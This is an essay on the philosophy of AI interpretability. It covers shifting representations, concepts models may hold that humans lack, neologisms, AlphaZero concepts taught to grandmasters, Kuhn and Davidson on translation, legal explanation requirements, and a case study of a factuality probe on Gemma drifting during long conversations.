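An animal's behaviour can stay the same when its neural activity changes, if whatever uses that activity is unaffected by the change or adjusts to it. Suppose a later group of neurons responds to the sum of two earlier ones. If the activity of the earlier two changes from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the sum is still 4 and the animal behaves as before. A researcher who has learned to read only the first neuron sees its activity fall by two thirds.

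Here the category keeps its meaning, but the neurons that carry it change. An explanation such as "the mouse turned left because of the cue" remains true, while an account of which neurons carried the cue goes out of date. The flips in Gemma, by contrast, took a few exchanges and no change to the model's weights, and the model's answers changed with them. A new conversation starts from the original activations.

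A model still in training is a closer parallel. In OLMo-1B, another open model that Bayazit and colleagues studied, accuracy on verb agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. If the hospital retrained its program and found that its flags were still right 97 per cent of the time, that accuracy would give the engineers no evidence that last year's probe still measured what it was labelled as measuring.

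## Can people understand categories they do not share?

When a label for one of a model's categories goes out of date, engineers can look for a better one, but they may not find it if the category depends on a distinction people have no word for. For example, a direction in the hospital program's activations might reliably affect which patients the program flags, even though no doctor can name anything those patients have in common.

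Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if a model's computation depends on it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. A concept that people might grasp with effort or a good explanation is merely unfamiliar. They conjecture that models have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour, and they think interpretability research needs some version of this to be true. In the strong version, people could understand everything important about a model's behaviour, given enough time and aids such as memory devices. In the weak version, they could understand most of it.

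Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either version and do not say which kinds of intelligence the conjecture covers. The weak version may also be too weak for some purposes, because people could understand most of what the hospital program does even if all its dangerous mistakes depended on the one category nobody understood.

### New words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes new words for people and models to share. Researchers who call a model's standard for answers "good" may assume that it matches their own. A new label, such as "good-M", reminds them that the two standards may differ. A short word also combines easily with others, as "house" does in "houseboat".

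Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but they expect many of the descriptions to be too long to use. Their new words therefore serve more to replace long descriptions than to express concepts that ordinary language cannot describe.

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The researchers add a new token with its own embedding and use it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". They pair each request with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training then adjusts only the new embedding to make the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the new token is absent.

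One new word taught a Gemma model to vary its answers. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even a hundred guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a number chosen at random. Someone guessing at random would have a chance of

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 69 per cent

after only ten guesses. With the new word in the request, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

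The researchers introduced another word, "good-M", to teach people something about Gemma. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained the word on the contrast between the best and worst. When they asked for "extremely good-M" answers, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good-M" answers. A request for an "extremely not good-M" tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, a kind of answer that Gemma often scored lowest. This shows a little about Gemma's standard, but the researchers did not test whether people could learn to use the word correctly.

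In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked Gemma what its new words meant. They tested each explanation by putting it in the request in place of the word. If b is the score of Gemma's usual answers for some quality, t is the score of the training examples and x is the score with the explanation, then the explanation closes

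(x − b) / (t − b)

of the gap. For seven simple qualities, such as brevity and flattery, the new words closed 92 per cent of the gap on average. Longer explanations, which a second model compiled from Gemma's replies, closed 83 per cent, and the best single-word synonyms 39 per cent.

Some synonyms worked on models but would baffle a person. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2, so "lack" closed about 65 per cent of the gap. It also worked on a Gemini model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Replacing a word with its explanation therefore tests whether the explanation affects a model, but not whether it makes sense to people.

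These odd synonyms may reveal less about the model's categories than they seem to. The researchers started the embedding for wrong answers from the word "single", and after training, Gemma's synonyms for the new word were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". They started the embedding for short answers from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Part of the starting word's meaning probably survived the training.

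Most of the new words also stood for qualities that people can already name. One exception was "likely", for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Anyone can understand that definition, but few people could pick out such answers by reading them. Gemma learned something about Gemini's standard from the new word, although the word did not teach that standard to any person. Gemma succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the word, and 28 per cent with five examples instead.

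### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people AlphaZero's concepts directly, without words. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It still shares many concepts with people. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could decode many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game.

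Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. Let **z**⁺(t) be its activation at step t of the chosen continuation, and **z**⁻(t) its activation at the same step of a worse one. The researchers looked for a vector **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

**v** · **z**⁺(t) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(t) at every step t.

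Such a vector may represent something that the chosen plan increases, like the freedom of a player's pieces. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

They then filtered the candidates to find concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A concept counted as new if its vector was easier to rebuild from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This second test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

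Four grandmasters who have held world championship titles each received puzzles for three or four concepts. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
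|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

One grandmaster improved from zero to two correct answers out of four on puzzles for a concept that the researchers struggle to describe. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn advance by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The advance weakens the protection of Black's king, so several moves later White can sacrifice its queen and still stand better. Without the advance, the same sacrifice loses. In another puzzle for the concept, one of AlphaZero's plans sacrifices a pawn beside its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately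 clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

The grandmasters' improvement may come from learning to expect surprising moves rather than from learning particular concepts. The researchers compared the chosen positions with random ones when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but they ran no similar comparison in which grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have come to expect surprises, though they think this is less likely with top players, who routinely look for such moves. They call the study, which had four participants, a proof of concept.

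The study also cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, since it tested only a few that another network had already learned. A concept that the network failed to learn might still be easy for a person.

Even the failures need not involve unfamiliar concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a player who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle for the same concept, because Black could try to keep an extra pawn. The player understood both space and pawns, but AlphaZero gave more weight to gaining space.

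### Finding a category before naming it

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) call a distinction a *xeno-representation* if a model uses it and no adequate human concept matches it. They suspect that researchers find familiar concepts in models partly because those are the concepts they look for. A probe, for instance, needs examples that somebody has already labelled. The lack of known xeno-representations is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

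They also give a counting argument that models could have such categories. A property of a model's internal state can be treated as the set of all states that have it. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are more such sets than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network running on one has a finite number of states, N, and 2ᴺ properties. Three units that can each be on or off have 8 states and 2⁸ = 256 properties. Three hundred such units have 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Anyone could in principle describe a property by listing the states that have it, but for most properties even the shortest description would need about 2³⁰⁰ binary digits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

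Pierucci and colleagues accept that this does not show that models *use* any such property, since most of these sets are arbitrary. A network could not use the ones that are too long to describe. Any distinction it uses must affect something it computes later, and its weights already specify those computations. A billion weights of 16 binary digits each take 16 billion digits to write down. An engineer could describe such a distinction by supplying the weights and adding a phrase like "the states that push unit 7 in the last layer above 2", which would be an enormous description but still far shorter than 2³⁰⁰ digits.

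The counting argument therefore gives no reason to expect xeno-representations in trained models. A distinction could instead be alien because nobody can understand its description, just as nobody can understand the hospital program from a printout of its weights.

The more useful part of the proposal separates *identifying* a representation from *interpreting* it. Engineers might find that a direction in the hospital program recurs across thousands of records, and that pushing activations along it changes the flags consistently. They could number it, monitor it and even remove it before anyone knew what it represented. Pierucci and colleagues would consider it a candidate xeno-representation if attempts to label it kept giving weak or inconsistent results while its effects stayed stable. Those attempts might also fail because nobody had yet thought of a good label, so a candidate could turn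 out to have an ordinary meaning.

But engineers who had found the "worried doctor" direction without interpreting it would have no reason to expect a change in the hospital's testing policy to cause trouble.

### Signs of a missing concept

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to detect that a vocabulary lacks a concept before anyone knows what the concept is, in *Concept frustration*. They imagine a navigator who believes the Earth is flat and uses her distances to the North and South Poles to find her way. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but on a round Earth, a traveller who dives deep into the ocean gets closer to both poles. The navigator's two concepts will seem to contradict each other until she adds a third, depth.

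The researchers look for such conflicts by training two models: one predicts an outcome using only concepts that people have named, and the other, a sparse autoencoder, finds unnamed features in the same activations. They measure how closely the directions for these concepts and features agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Let Z be the agreement between two named concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be each concept's agreement with an unnamed feature. The feature *frustrates* the pair if Z and S₁S₂ have opposite signs, and the strength of the frustration is the absolute value of S₁S₂.

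For the navigator, Z might be −0.8, because the two distances usually move in opposite directions. If depth has an agreement of −0.6 with one distance and −0.5 with the other, the product S₁S₂ is 0.3. Two quantities that both tend to move opposite to a third would normally move together, but these two usually move in opposite directions, so depth frustrates them with a strength of 0.3.

Parisini and colleagues measure frustration by giving more weight to directions that affect the model's predictions, especially in borderline cases. In 50 simulated treasure hunts on a round world and 50 on a flat one, weighted frustration was higher on the round world, while an unweighted measure did not reliably distinguish the two. The researchers also detected frustration in real language and image tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the model represented the known ones.

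The method can miss an important concept. In the simulated flat world, depth still helps determine how far away the treasure is, but it is unrelated to the distances to the Poles and so causes no frustration.

A conflict can also be misleading. In the hospital program's two-unit layer, the directions for "worried doctor", "diabetic parent" and "steroids" are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an agreement of −0.5 if all directions count equally. For an engineer who knew only the first two, Z would be −0.5 and S₁S₂ would be 0.25. She would rightly conclude that a concept was missing. But because the conflict would come from fitting three features into two units, she could not infer from it how steroids relate to worried doctors or diabetic parents.

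### Kuhn and Davidson on translation

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a scientific revolution can change the meanings of scientists' words so much that the old and new theories have no fully common language. Followers of Ptolemy counted the sun and moon as planets, but Copernicus removed the sun from the category and added the Earth. A modern astronomer can list everything that Ptolemy called a planet, but no modern word groups those objects together for the same reasons.

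Kuhn later limited this claim to small groups of terms that people have to learn together. The rest of the language stays the same, which lets scientists compare the theories. He also distinguished translating a language from learning it. A historian can learn to think in terms of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things released, and can teach others to do so, even if the historian cannot translate every old sentence into a modern one.

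The grandmasters studied worked examples and may have learned AlphaZero's concepts from them, much as Kuhn thought physics students learn what "force" means by solving standard problems. The new words that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose would let people borrow a term they cannot neatly translate. If Kuhn is right, however, some of a model's categories may make sense only in groups, and researchers who label features one at a time could miss what someone studying several together would understand.

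Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. To recognize a stranger's noises as a language, we have to connect at least some of them with beliefs about the world, which means we have begun to translate them. We also can't suppose that the stranger's sentences are true but untranslatable, because we use translation to understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson also pointed out that Kuhn explained the old theories in modern language. Kuhn's distinction between learning and translating partly answers this, since a historian can use modern English to teach old terms that have no modern equivalent.

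Davidson's argument is about speakers, and engineers can show that a direction in a network's activations affects the output without translating anything. So the argument doesn't rule out mechanisms that nobody can interpret. It is a stronger objection to calling such a mechanism an alien *concept*. To train a probe for a concept, researchers have to pick out cases that fall under it, so they could never use a probe to confirm that a model had a concept wholly beyond their reach. If they picked out the cases by listing examples, they would already have started to translate the concept.

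Davidson thought partial failures of translation were possible but had no sharp boundary. If a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast further back, he may have misjudged the mast's position or may use "yawl" differently from us. We choose an interpretation by assuming he is right about most other things, and more than one interpretation may fit. Similarly, AlphaZero may have a different concept of a good position from ours, or the same concept and a different opinion about how much space matters. Whether Gemma changed its category "factual" or only its view of chakras may be the same kind of question. On Davidson's view, if two interpretations account equally well for everything the model does, there need not be a further fact that decides between them.

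Kuhn's view more easily allows for a real difference in concepts. If AlphaZero groups positions in a way that cuts across the grandmasters' categories, as Ptolemy's planets cut across ours, they would have to learn the new grouping, because changing how much they value space or pawns would not reproduce its choices. The study cannot show which description is right, because it measured only whether the players chose AlphaZero's move.

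Neither philosopher's argument limits how much work it might take to understand a category. A category that takes ten thousand pages to explain in English is still translatable by Davidson's standard, even if nobody reads all of the explanation.

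## What would count as adequate understanding of a changing model?

Doctors at the hospital need a short, usable explanation of why its program flags patients. It will leave out a great deal, and the next retraining may make it wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a person must grasp to understand something, and their disagreements matter more when that thing keeps changing.

### Being able to use an explanation

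The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Beisbart lists six, which can be illustrated with the woman of 52 whom the hospital's program flagged because her record contained six blood-sugar tests. Someone who understands the flag can follow that explanation when a colleague gives it, and can give it in their own words. They can conclude from the six tests that the program will probably flag the woman, and can name the tests as the reason when told about the flag. The other two abilities concern similar cases. They can work out what the program would do if the record contained two tests, and can say what would have to be different for the program not to flag the woman.

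Beisbart finds the first four abilities uninteresting in someone who already knows the explanation. A doctor who has only memorized "it counts the tests" more or less has them. Answering the "what if" questions is harder, and retraining makes it harder still. If the retrained program ignores the count, the doctor will answer such questions as fluently as before, but her answers will be wrong.

De Regt (2015) also treats understanding as a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. On this view, the theory must be intelligible but need not be true. A theory is intelligible, roughly, if it has qualities that scientists value because they make it easier to build models with it. A good sign of this is that people can see what the theory implies without an exact calculation. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as particles hitting the walls of a box can see that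 squeezing the box will raise the pressure. A doctor who thinks of the program as detecting when doctors are worried can likewise predict that a clinic with an anxious new doctor will get more flags. The engineers' printout of every weight is more accurate, but nobody can use it to make such predictions.

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, likewise propose defining understanding by what people can do. This suits a changing model because others can retest an ability after each change. People would probably still feel that they understood the model after retraining, whether or not they did.

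### Simplifications that are false but good enough

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, combines these ideas. A person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation that describes the relevant causal patterns, and is able to make use of that information. The explanation can be false in places. Science is full of *idealizations*, which deliberately describe things as they are not, and Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law,

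PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as taking up almost no space and not attracting one another. Van der Waals's equation corrects both errors,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

with a constant a for the attraction and another, b, for the size of the molecules. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two formulas differ by less than half a per cent. In half a litre, the ideal law gives a pressure of about 50 bar and van der Waals's equation about 40. Students can still learn a lot from the simpler law, because physicists know where it stops working.

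Fleisher uses the comparison to defend LIME, the method that might report "sneeze" and "headache" as the reasons for a diagnosis of flu. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the network on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Critics call the result a rationalization, because the weighted sum works quite differently from the network it is supposed to explain and sometimes gives a different answer.

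Both complaints are correct, but they apply to the gas law too. Fleisher argues that a falsehood can help in three ways: it can make a model simple enough to follow, mark something as unimportant by setting it to zero, or remove real influences that would hide the pattern of interest. To explain why vampire bats feed unlucky neighbours, for instance, biologists use a model that falsely assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. The model isolates the long-term benefit of sharing.

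Suppose the hospital's program adds 10 points to a patient's risk score for each blood-sugar test up to the eighth, and nothing after that. For the woman with six tests, LIME would estimate that each test adds about 10 points. That is right for a seventh test, but for a rise to twelve tests it implies 60 extra points when the program would add 20. A doctor who knows that the estimate holds only for small changes can use it safely.

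Fleisher admits that current explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered most, and that some are easy to manipulate. A false explanation may therefore be a mistake or a deception instead of an idealization. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to separate idealizations from these failures. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had argued against using black boxes for high-stakes decisions because explanations of them "must be wrong". Sullivan replies that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth.

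However, physicists had to find the limits of the gas law only once, because carbon dioxide will behave next year as it does now. The limits of a LIME explanation can change whenever the engineers retrain the hospital's program.

### The link between the model and the world

Scientists often want to use a model to understand something else, such as a disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that what limits them is usually *link uncertainty* rather than the model's complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to explain.

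She begins with a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling built from two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though no coin moves merely because it is in a local minority. The model explains how segregation *could* arise without prejudice in institutions. It did not explain segregation in any real city until researchers had evidence about why people move house, which following each coin around the board would not have provided. Some limited evidence came only many years later.

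Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another sorts photographs from dating websites by sexual orientation. Its makers took its success as support for a theory that orientation depends on hormones before birth, but the network used cues such as grooming and profile-picture conventions, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

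The third, the network that predicts schizophrenia and many other diseases from medical records, falls in between. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected that doctors test so many people for diabetes at routine check-ups that the frequency of tests no longer separated the sick from the healthy. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, a weakness it shares with the imaginary hospital's program.

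Her comparison shows that evidence about the link matters, but not that knowledge of the network is unimportant. Sullivan points out that someone using a program to calculate factorials need not know whether it multiplies upwards from 1 or downwards from the given number. But the user does know that the program calculates factorials, and nobody can give a comparable description of what a large network calculates. Researchers also need to know what a network uses before they can look for evidence that connects it to the world. For example, only someone who had noticed the grooming could ask whether hormones affect it. Better knowledge of the network therefore tends to accompany better evidence about the link.

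This reply is compatible with Sullivan's other work. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that when mistakes would be more harmful, scientists need both stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about how it works internally.

Sullivan has since extended the comparison with Schelling's coins, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, by treating scientific machine-learning models as highly idealized toy models. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that the comparison credits these models with too much explanation. A network can reveal that one quantity carries information about another, and the data may support this well, yet nobody may know the causal mechanism connecting them. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty*.

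Jensen's diagnosis is more useful in the hospital's case. Data from fifty more hospitals could show beyond doubt that the number of tests predicts diabetes, without showing that it would no longer do so under a new testing policy. An explanation can go out of date when the world changes as well as when the model does.

### Adequate for what?

How much understanding is enough depends on what a person needs it for. An administrator who wants to predict when the program will fail mainly needs to know that it counts tests. An engineer who wants to stop it from counting them has to find where in the network the count has its effect, and what else would change if she removed it. A medical researcher who hopes to learn about diabetes needs to understand the mechanism outside the program. The woman may only want to know why she received a letter and whether the reason was a good one.

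Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, observe that people affected by a decision mostly want to know what justifies it, not how the software works. But whoever gives them the justification has to know something about how the software reached the decision, because otherwise that justification may have played no part in it. Fleisher makes a similar point about a bank that tells an applicant her income was too low. If something else caused the refusal, the bank has not given her the explanation it owes her.

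European law now sets some requirements for such an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's data protection law entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court ruled that they can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests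 against the customer's.

The word "actually" seems to exclude an explanation that is only plausible. The remark about different data describes one of Hills's abilities almost exactly. But the ruling concerns a decision already made, and a customer may want to use the explanation later. She might learn that another 200 euros in monthly income would have got her the contract. If the company retrains its model before she applies again, this will still be true of the old decision but may be bad advice. The company also has to keep the old model, or good enough records of it, to answer questions about old decisions.

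The maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to it, which would make frequent retraining of an AI model impractical. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the maker has been able to ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then release new versions without another review if they follow the plan, but a change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

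A plan for the diabetes program might allow retraining every three months on new records, as long as accuracy stays above 95 per cent overall and above 90 per cent for patients over eighty. It would not allow the maker to start using the program on children. Such a plan controls what the program does after a change, but does not ensure that last year's explanation of the program is still true.

### Tests for an explanation of a changing model

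These accounts and examples suggest five tests. First, an explanation of a model should state where it holds. Physicists can use the gas law because they know its range, and the FDA's plans fix a range in advance. Second, the explanation should let people predict altered cases correctly, as Hills's "what if" questions and the court's remark about different data both require. For a claim about a model's internals, that means predicting the effect of an intervention on its activations. Third, people need a way to detect that a category has shifted, because the model may change without notice. Fourth, Jensen's point about mechanisms is a reason to ask what drives the shift, since without an answer nobody can tell when it will happen again. Fifth, someone has to repeat the old checks after the model changes, because the earlier results don't cover its new state.

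Institutions and researchers already do some of this, though seldom for internal categories.

| Test | Established practice | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A stated range of validity | Limits on the approved uses of a medical device | Stated limits for the label on an internal category |
| Correct predictions under intervention | A common method in research on model internals | Requiring it before anyone relies on a label |
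| A way to notice a shift | Tracking a system's error rates after release | Tracking what its internal categories mean |
| An account of what drives the shift | Investigating some failures after they happen | Explaining shifts well enough to predict the next |
| Renewed checking afterwards | Retesting after a planned update | Retesting in the middle of a conversation |

### A factuality probe in a long conversation

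Suppose a company uses the factuality probe of Lampinen and colleagues to catch false statements by a chatbot based on the largest Gemma 3 model. After a long conversation about chakras, that probe came to rank false answers about them above true ones.

The probe does fairly well on **range** if the company claims only a modest one. It works on yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity, and it continued to work on them during long conversations. Its success on those questions was not a fully independent result, because the researchers chose which layer of the network to read partly by how well the probe did on generic questions in the same conversations that they later used as tests. The company should also state which model the range applies to. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights got only 52 per cent of the questions about consciousness right before any conversation,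 so the researchers had no baseline from which to measure a shift. The chakra conversation refutes any claim that the probe works for every statement at every point.

The researchers did not test the probe by **intervention**. The label "factual" implies that changing an activation along the probe's direction should affect what the model goes on to treat as true. They did test a related direction, and its effect reversed in only one of two long conversations, so success in one conversation is a poor guide to the next.

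Engineers could detect a shift by regularly putting questions with known answers to a copy of the conversation and checking whether the probe still ranks the true answers higher. Generic questions would be a bad choice, because the probe remained accurate on them while it failed on questions about chakras. When the model later criticized its own replies, the probe partly recovered on chakras but became less accurate on the generic questions, although the model still answered about 95 per cent of those correctly. An engineer who watched only generic questions would have seen little wrong while the probe was failing on chakras, and might have reported a problem when it began to recover on them.

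Questions on the topic of the conversation work much better. Suppose the probe normally ranks the true answer higher for 90 per cent of such questions, and the engineers sound an alarm if it gets six or more of 20 wrong. If the questions are independent, the chance of exactly k errors is

C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 20. Adding this up for six errors or more gives a false alarm in about 1 per cent of checks. If the probe has reversed so far that it is right only 40 per cent of the time, the engineers will miss the problem in about two checks in a thousand. If its accuracy has slipped to 70 per cent, they will miss it in about 42 per cent of checks. Twenty questions are thus enough to detect a reversal but not a gradual decline.

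Somebody also has to write those questions and know the answers, which is hard for a disputed topic such as machine consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues made a separate set of questions for each topic and filtered it by hand, which is one reason they studied so few conversations. Asking a question may also change the model's activations, which the researchers could not rule out.

They also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that behaves like truth but uses no labelled answers. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90 per cent of the generic questions correctly at the start. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than guessing even on generic questions, so the company could not avoid labelling by switching to this method.

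The probe only partly meets the requirement to explain **what drives the shift**. The idea that the model takes on a role fits its partial recovery as a critic, but nobody has established a mechanism or explained why some roles have so little effect. The company could reasonably treat a change of role as a warning sign, but it could not promise that the probe is safe in conversations without such a change.

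Renewed checking is possible but hard to time. A manufacturer knows when it has updated a device, but Gemma's activations could shift back and forth as the speaker changes, so a check after one message could be out of date by the next. The engineers also cannot fit a new probe after each alarm and trust it, because the probe may track the expected answer instead of the true one.

The company could sensibly use the probe to flag doubtful answers to generic questions for a person to check. It should not treat a good score late in a conversation as evidence that the chatbot is telling the truth about the subject being discussed.

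### Is this only better reliability testing?

A reliabilist may say that none of this is understanding. Stating a range, watching for errors and testing again are how anyone establishes that an instrument is reliable, and Durán counts such things as reliability indicators. Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar conclusion about images of black holes. They compare opaque methods with instruments such as microscopes, which people learned to trust without knowing how they worked. They argue that astronomers should use an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks, and that there is then little need to make it interpretable.

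The objection is right about three of the five tests, because a technician could state the probe's range, run the topic questions and repeat them after an alarm without knowing what the probe measures. That may be enough where every important output can be checked independently.

Predictions under intervention and an account of what drives a shift both concern cases that nobody has tested. Suppose two probes have scored identically on every test so far, but one tracks truth and the other tracks the speaker's apparent convictions. Predicting which probe will fail when the model plays a sincere believer in astrology requires knowing what each one tracks, because their scores are the same.

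The reliabilist can reply that a test with a sincere believer would have separated the probes. That is true, and engineers should add the test. But they would first have to think of it among an unlimited number of possible conversations, and an explanation makes that one stand out. Once they have run the test, its result joins the record, and the explanation helps them choose the next one.

A person affected by a decision also cannot learn the reasons for it from the system's reliability. The customer who was refused a phone contract could learn that the credit check is right 97 per cent of the time and still not know whether it used her income, her address or somebody else's debts.
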